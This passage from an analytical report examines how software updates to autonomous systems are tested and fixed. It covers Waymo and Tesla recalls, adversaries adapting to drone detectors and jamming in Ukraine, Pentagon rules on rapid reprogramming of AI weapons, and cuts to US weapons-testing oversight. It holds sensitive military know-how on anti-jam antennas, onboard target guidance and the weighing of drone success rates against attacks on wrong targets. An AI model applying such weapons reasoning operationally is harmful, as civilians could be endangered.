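Waymo's monitoring found the first known event soon after the broad deployment, but Waymo didn't finish repairing the cars until 56 days after that event. The staged release doesn't seem to have helped catch the fault, since Waymo lists no event from the nearly four weeks between the release date and the broad deployment. Perhaps few of the first cars to receive the new version encountered a stopped school bus.

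According to the federal filing, the November update repaired the fault, though some news reports blamed the update for causing it. The update prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) states that the recall removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road, but the filing mentions no such withdrawal. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo submitted the filing. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault.

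### School-bus incidents after the repair

When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December 2025, it said it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). This is a weaker claim than saying the cars would now stay stopped every time. The company considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

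Eight weeks after the last car received the repair, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other cars also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

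This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall, because the car stopped correctly and moved on after a person gave a wrong answer. The November repair gives staying stopped priority over not blocking traffic, but that helps little if a remote assistant has just told the system that the signals are off. Suppose the software asks for help at one stopped school bus in ten, and the assistants answer wrongly one time in 100. Even if the software made no mistakes of its own, the cars would pass one bus in 1,000. A test of the repair therefore has to include the remote assistants, with the same images and time pressure they have at work.

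The Austin school district reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents together, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have published a probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

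Neither statement settles whether the repair worked. Suppose NHTSA's count covers nine school weeks with the faulty software and 27 with the repaired version. If the repair had done nothing, three quarters of the incidents would fall in the second period (27 ÷ 36). If only a bare majority did, the weekly rate would have dropped by about two thirds. The fleet also grew, so the drop per car would be larger, and after the publicity schools may have reported more of the incidents they recorded. Outsiders can't do the real calculation because the total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

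The absence of citations is also weak evidence, because the failure on 22 September 2025 led to no citation, and schools close for much of the summer.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the same defect, in which a car on a faster road may slow but not stop for a flooded lane it has detected. The fault was in how the car responded after detecting the water, so a better water detector would not have fixed it.

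In the flood filing, unlike the school-bus one, Waymo doesn't identify the release in which the fault began. The filing covers 3,791 vehicles and gives the production dates as 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026. In the school-bus filing, the same field held the dates of the first faulty release and the repair. The 2022 date therefore probably means that Waymo regards every version since then as affected. The fault seems to have existed for years before a car encountered the kind of flood that exposed it, although Waymo doesn't state this outright.

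Waymo responded on the day of the incident by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. Like the border agency's ban on flying over snow, these restrictions are a stopgap, and they protect the cars only from floods that can be predicted from the weather data and maps.

The restriction did not complete the recall. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

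### Freeway construction zones

A second recall that spring followed two groups of incidents on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

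On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first set of measures dealt with planned closures and ramp signs, so it may not have helped much where cones marked the closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

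It began sending out new software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June. The new version is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Remote assistants can also do more to help a car that has driven into one.

As with the school buses, part of the repair changes the balance between two reasonable aims, so tests need to cover both. A car that has become more reluctant to cross a line of cones might also be slower to swerve around debris, and testing only in construction zones would miss that.

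The affected dates again start on 17 March 2022, and the filing doesn't list a release that introduced the fault. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. Most likely, the fault was old but the cars rarely encountered freeway construction until Waymo expanded their operating domain. A later release could still have made it worse, and nothing in the filing rules that out.

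The June repair was insufficient. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

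The resulting recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. At the end of November it had no software remedy, so the cars were staying off freeways. The incidents on Waymo's list begin more than three months after freeway service resumed. If there were none before that, a summer without incidents was poor evidence that the repair had worked.

### Tesla's Autopilot repair

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver, so it isn't driverless. But Tesla updates its cars in much the same way as Waymo, and one of Tesla's recall repairs introduced a new fault.

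In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla delivered the remedy in software version 2023.44.30. In January 2024, it recalled about 200,000 cars running that version or certain closely related ones (recall 24V-035) because unstable software could prevent the rear-view camera's picture from appearing when the driver reversed.

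The new fault was unrelated to the purpose of the update and affected only Model S, X and Y cars from the 2023 model year with a newer on-board computer. A test of the Autopilot changes would probably have missed it, and so would a test of reversing in cars with the older computer. Tesla fixed it with another update.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened an inquiry on 25 April 2024 into whether the Autopilot remedy had worked. The regulator had already found 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed. In nine, the car struck a vehicle, object or person ahead, and six involved a loss of grip. In the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the automatic steering, which switched it off while the cruise control stayed on.

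NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, adds two other concerns. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the regulator's engineers found no difference in when warnings to an inattentive driver began between cars with and without the remedy. The remedy also included a setting that lets drivers switch Autopilot on with a single pull of a lever. With this setting on, if the driver accidentally overrides the automatic steering, the cruise control also turns off, so the car slows noticeably and the driver realises that the automatic steering is off. Tesla left the setting off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it even while driving.

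The 20 crashes show that the remedy didn't prevent every crash of the kinds NHTSA had investigated, but they don't show how many it prevented. To find out, NHTSA needs crash rates, and it asked Tesla for the weekly distance cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy. That comparison could still mislead if the drivers who installed the update first were more careful than the rest.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of the total, as remedied. A car counts as remedied even if its driver never turns on the optional setting, so the figure doesn't show whether the update worked. By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the inquiry opened, NHTSA did not appear to have published a conclusion.

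### New faults, old faults and incomplete repairs

The table sorts these cases by how the fault relates to the update. It also includes Tesla's October 2021 recall, issued after an update caused false collision warnings in cars that had just come out of a low-power mode.

| Case | Kind of fault | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2021: false collision warnings | New | Tesla's filing names the update |
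| Waymo, August 2025: leaving a stopped school bus | New | Waymo's filing names the release |
| Tesla, version 2023.44.30: missing rear-view picture | New | The recall covers specific versions |
| Waymo: flooded roads | Old, newly exposed (probably) | Affected dates go back to 2022 |
| Waymo: freeway construction zones | Old, newly exposed (probably) | The same, and freeway service was new |
| Waymo, autumn 2026: closed freeway lanes | Incomplete repair | Incidents continued after the June update |
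| Waymo, from November 2025: school buses | Possibly an incomplete repair | NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating |
| Tesla: Autopilot misuse | Possibly an incomplete repair | NHTSA has published no conclusion |

Faults introduced by an update call for different precautions from faults that were already there. Engineers can find a new fault by running the old and new versions through the same situations, and they can often remove it by going back to the old version. Waymo's July 2025 software didn't have the school-bus fault but presumably did have the flood fault, so comparing it with the August release wouldn't have revealed the flood fault, and going back to it wouldn't have removed it. To find old faults, engineers have to test the system in conditions it hasn't met yet, especially before they extend its operating domain to places such as freeways.

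An incomplete repair often passes a test based on the incidents that prompted it. After the Phoenix events, for example, a test with more ramp closure signs might have gone well without showing how the cars handled cones. Engineers should vary the test situations widely and include the parts of the system outside the car, such as the remote assistants.

### Why the cases give no rate of harmful updates

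In three of the eight cases, the update created a new fault, but nobody can use these cases to calculate how often updates do harm, because manufacturers don't file recall reports for updates that cause no trouble. Three harmful updates would be 10 percent of 30 releases but 1 percent of 300.

Successful repairs are also hard to find in the recall record. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that it closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had released a software update in early 2022. TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that incident reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. The first figure may cover a different length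 of time from the others, and some owners may have stopped reporting the problem. The update probably still helped, but outsiders can see this only because NHTSA already had a case open.

The count of harmful updates is incomplete too, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed and reported. Passing a stopped school bus is unusually easy to notice. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record cars driving past its stop arms. NHTSA's first investigation of the problem, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), began with media reports. An update that made cars pass cyclists 20 centimetres closer might not lead to any citations, videos or recall.

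The drone builder can calculate how often its own updates make the drone worse, because it also knows about the updates that went well. It would have to apply the same tests to every update, including those nobody complained about. Suppose it finds that two of its last 24 monthly updates made the drone clearly worse in some condition. The rate would be about 8 percent, but with so few updates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 27 percent.

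## Upgrading against an adversary that adapts

An adversary adapts when a builder fixes a weakness, unlike the floods and closed lanes that caused problems for Waymo's cars. Smugglers who lose three loads try a new disguise, and an army whose jammers stop working builds better ones. The builder therefore has to update its system more often and has less time to test each update.

### How countermeasures differ from drift

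Suppose smugglers cover their trucks with twenty patterns of tarpaulin. The patrol drone's detector finds 99 percent of trucks under nineteen of the patterns but only 19 percent under the twentieth. If the smugglers pick patterns at random, the detector finds 95 percent of trucks. Once they notice which trucks get through, they all switch to the twentieth pattern and the rate drops to 19 percent.

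The builder retrains the detector on recent footage. The detector now finds 99 percent of trucks under the twentieth pattern, but its detection rate under the seventh has fallen to 60 percent. The average over all twenty patterns still rises to 97 percent, and a test on last month's footage gives 99 percent because nearly every truck in it has the twentieth pattern. When the smugglers discover the seventh pattern and switch to it, the real rate falls to 60 percent.

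Field data show what the adversary did before the update, which may be a poor guide to what it will do next. The lowest detection rate across all the disguises smugglers could use is more informative than the average, but the builder can test only the disguises it has thought of.

Monitoring is also less reliable. Suppose the original detector is still in use and the smugglers save the twentieth pattern for their most valuable loads. If two vehicles in 100 carry that pattern, the average number of misses rises from 5 to about 6.5. The agency's CUSUM rule tolerates an average of 7, so it could take months to raise an alarm while the most valuable loads get through.

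Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that a weapon works against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A fixed set of test images can't show this, so testers need people who play the enemy and can change their tactics after seeing how the weapon responds.

### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a common countermeasure, last-mile targeting. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it after the link fails. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow. Newer versions use a neural network to recognise the vehicle itself.

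Manufacturers often add this function as a retrofit. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes modules made of a small chip with software and sometimes a camera. The same module can fit many kinds of drone. Companies train small models on small datasets, so they can retrain them quickly and run them on cheap chips. Automatic recognition can also detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but only if the models keep receiving new data from the field.

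Russia is making similar changes. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, told The Strategist, an Australian policy site, that new Russian strike drones recognise targets on board and guide themselves at the end of the flight. Long-range drones mostly navigate by satellite, so Ukraine jams those signals instead of a pilot's link. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, September 2026) reported that Russian drones would soon carry anti-jam antennas with 20 elements. Such an antenna combines the signals from its elements so that those from a jammer's direction cancel out. In principle, n elements can cancel jammers in n − 1 directions, so eight well-spaced jammers could defeat an eight-element antenna but not one with 20.

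A drone can also stop relying on satellites. *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) cites a monitoring channel's claim that the Geran-5 can steer by images of the ground below, though Ukrainian officials have not confirmed this. Jamming would not affect such a system, but fog or fresh snow might.

Public sources rarely give a fixed interval between updates to guidance software. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy hardware within weeks, which is one reason Ukrainian companies encrypt their software. The cycle of adaptation is better documented in air defence. Ukraine learned to shoot down up to 90 percent of Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones, according to Digi.no's *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina*, a Norwegian report based on Reuters. Russia responded with jet-powered drones that reach 500 kilometres an hour, and its use of them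 grew sixfold over three summer months in 2026.

At the start of that summer, almost half of the jet drones got through. Ukraine shot down 55 percent of them in September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). By early December the share was 77.4 percent, according to a figure from Ukraine's General Staff quoted in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). These numbers come from a government at war, and the last may cover only one week. They still suggest that a major advantage lasts for months, so a test campaign of several months could use up most of an upgrade's useful life.

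Fixes don't always come in time. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes research that found Russian guided bombs became much more accurate during 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming.

### Hit rates and field trials

CSIS reports that onboard autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. But the military sometimes counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so not all of these are direct hits.

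A manufacturer gives similar numbers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, which makes a guidance module for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent, though he called the results preliminary. In the same article, CSIS researcher Kate Bondar suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

Even an honest before-and-after comparison can mislead if pilots use the new drones for different targets. Suppose both old and new drones hit 30 percent of moving vehicles and 70 percent of parked ones. If a brigade sends nine in ten old drones after moving vehicles and nine in ten new ones after parked vehicles, it would record hit rates of 34 percent for the old and 66 percent for the new. The module would seem to nearly double the hit rate without having any effect. A brigade could avoid this by choosing at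 random which drone to launch at each target, though few commanders would want to do that in battle.

The choice of targets may well matter here. A pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. He expected wider use of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect.

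Other published numbers measure different things. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by mid-range drones, some of which use AI guidance. The strikes show that the drones are useful, but calculating a hit rate would require the number launched. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports on a study by the British institute RUSI, in which Ukrainian officers estimated that about 10 percent of drones reach well-defended targets. That figure also reflects drones that air defences shoot down before better guidance in the last kilometre could help.

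Much of the testing seems to consist of demonstrations and use at the front. The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car and sent the images to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually found the car. This was a good test of recovery, but a single flight can't show how often the drone would recover.

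None of these figures includes attacks on the wrong target. According to Bondar, models trained on video from cheap cameras can distinguish a tank from a person, but not reliably a soldier from a civilian. Ukrainian forces currently have people decide whether to attack.

### Rapid reprogramming as a safety requirement

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly use new input data to reprogram the autonomy algorithms of any weapon with AI. This helps the weapon keep up with an enemy. For safety, before autonomous weapons that need senior approval are fielded, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram them fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in operation.

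Speed matters for safety because a fault keeps doing harm until somebody fixes it:

expected harmful events = rate per mission × missions per day × days until correction

Suppose an army arms the patrol drones and flies 100 missions a day, and a fault makes them attack the wrong target once in 1,000 missions. If a correction takes 30 days, the army should expect three such attacks before it arrives, compared with 0.3 if it takes three days. The army could ground the drones immediately, but if soldiers depend on them for protection, their commander may decide to keep flying with a known fault. The commander is less likely to do so if the correction will arrive quickly.

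The directive doesn't say how many hours or days count as rapid. A useful test would time the whole process, since retraining may be a small part of it. If a team needs two days to collect footage of a new disguise, one to label it, one to retrain the detector, one to test it and three to get it to every unit, the correction takes eight days. Doubling the speed of the training computers would save only half a day.

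A fast update route also creates risks. An enemy who breaks into it could alter every drone at once, and a rushed fix can introduce a new fault. The directive's rules on re-testing and new approvals still apply to quick fixes, so engineers may be able to rewrite a weapon's software much faster than officials can approve the changes.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose enemy countermeasures have cut the armed drones' success rate to 40 percent. An update would restore it to 80 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the update has a fault and succeeds in only 20 percent of missions. The average after immediate release is:

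0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77 percent

Waiting therefore loses 37 percentage points per mission. On this measure, immediate release is better as long as the chance of a fault is below two in three.

Testing adds little to the average. With a perfect test, the army would keep the old version whenever the update was faulty, and the average would be 78 percent (0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40), only one point better than releasing the update untested. The average is 37 points lower on each day of testing and one point higher on each later day, so a one-day test is worthwhile only if the update stays useful for more than 37 days afterwards, which it won't if the enemy responds within a month.

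The army would also notice this kind of fault quickly. If it withdraws the update when four or fewer of the first ten missions succeed, it has a 97 percent chance of withdrawing a faulty version and less than a 1 percent chance of withdrawing a good one.

But the sum treats every unsuccessful mission as equally bad, whether the drone hits an empty field or an ambulance. Suppose the old version and a sound update both attack the wrong target once in 1,000 missions, while a faulty update does so 50 times:

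| Per 1,000 missions | Successful missions | Attacks on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 400 | 1 |
| Update without the fault | 800 | 1 |
| Update with the fault | 200 | 50 |
| Average after immediate release | 770 | 3.45 |

Immediate release now means 370 more successes and an average of 2.45 more attacks on the wrong target. It is worthwhile only if 151 successes outweigh one such attack, which engineers can't settle by calculation. Most likely nothing gets worse, but there is a one-in-twenty chance of 50 attacks on the wrong target.

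Field use is a bad way to discover this side of the fault. The faulty version has only a 40 percent chance of attacking the wrong target at least once in ten missions. Even if it does, the drone may destroy itself and its recording in the attack, so nobody would know what it hit.

A short test for attacks on wrong targets changes the result. Suppose the army spends one day running the update on 60 recorded or simulated scenes that contain civilian vehicles. If the fault appears in one scene in 20, the test has a 95 percent chance of revealing it. The delay means about 37 fewer successful missions. If the drones would otherwise have flown for 30 days with the fault unnoticed, the test cuts the expected number of additional wrongful attacks from about 7 to 0.3. These estimates assume that the scenes resemble those the drones will meet, which is hard to arrange when the enemy can disguise its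 trucks as civilian ones.

The army could use the update at once in areas without civilians and wait for the test before using it near villages. Directive 3000.09 allows such judgements. In defining failure, it calls for reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it rules out minimizing risk by never attacking anything.

The sum also treats the 40 percent as fixed, although the enemy may improve its countermeasures while the army waits. But releasing the update gives the enemy its first chance to study it.

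### Speed and test capacity in the United States

American officials have largely argued for speed. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". An Air Force official made much the same case to Breaking Defense after the YFQ-42A crash. Their strongest argument is that soldiers also die when a useful weapon arrives late, and those deaths don't appear in test reports.

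The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, says in its AI strategy memo of 9 January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and calls for updates faster than the enemy can adapt. It also tells officials to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. This deadline is for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so it could affect a mission planner built on one but would not normally apply to a drone's image detector.

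The memo requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Much of Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though the memo doesn't mention the directive.

Before that, Hegseth had reduced the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees the testing of major weapons and directs much of the re-testing under Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of 27 May, limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. The memo said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year and that an internal review had found redundant work. Before the cuts, the office had 126 civilian posts,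 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, in some cases because testing was complete or the programme had ended. There are still 3.8 programmes per civilian post, compared with 2.1 before, not counting the lost contractors.

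Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Military Times notes that the gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which matters because enemies keep changing their jamming. However, GAO's finding concerns a risk, and it did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed. The armed services run most of the tests, so a smaller oversight office doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests.

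In August 2026, members of Congress wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse the cuts. They also said that all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Outsiders had used those reports to learn about faults in major weapons.

Analysts can favour stronger testing without wanting it to be slower. CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Safe and Effective* (2025) shared simulation tools and models of enemy threats, so that programmes don't each have to build their own. It also suggests adapting safety rules for tests in which no crew is at risk. In December 2025, GAO called for testers to join programmes earlier and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but had not yet carried out any of them, according to the August letter.

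Hegseth's formula is sound when it means taking more risks in test flights. Cutting the capacity to find faults increases operational risk, because testers miss more of them. Faster updates therefore call for more test capacity. An army that wants to check every update for wrong targets in one day needs the test scenes, simulators and staff ready before the enemy changes its tactics.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, reflects both aims. It encourages teams to write software with AI but treats the resulting code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. Teams must check an AI system's performance before deployment and monitor it continuously in use. Testers should accept suitable automated test results and operational data as evidence,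 which could shorten re-testing.

Human review may become the slowest step. If a reviewer can check 200 lines an hour and an AI system writes 10,000 lines overnight, the review takes 50 hours. A team under pressure might start to approve code without reading it closely. Reading the code helps little when a detector has been retrained, because the change is in millions of weights that no reviewer can interpret. For these changes, the requirement to measure performance before and after deployment is more useful. The instruction exempts software funded as research or early prototypes until it moves into acquisition or use, so it may not apply to some experimental drones.

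The Pentagon is also planning a command for autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission includes a duty to "operationalize adaptation", and that it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to authorise parts of the plan. The mission statement mentions building and sustaining uncrewed systems quickly, but not testing them.
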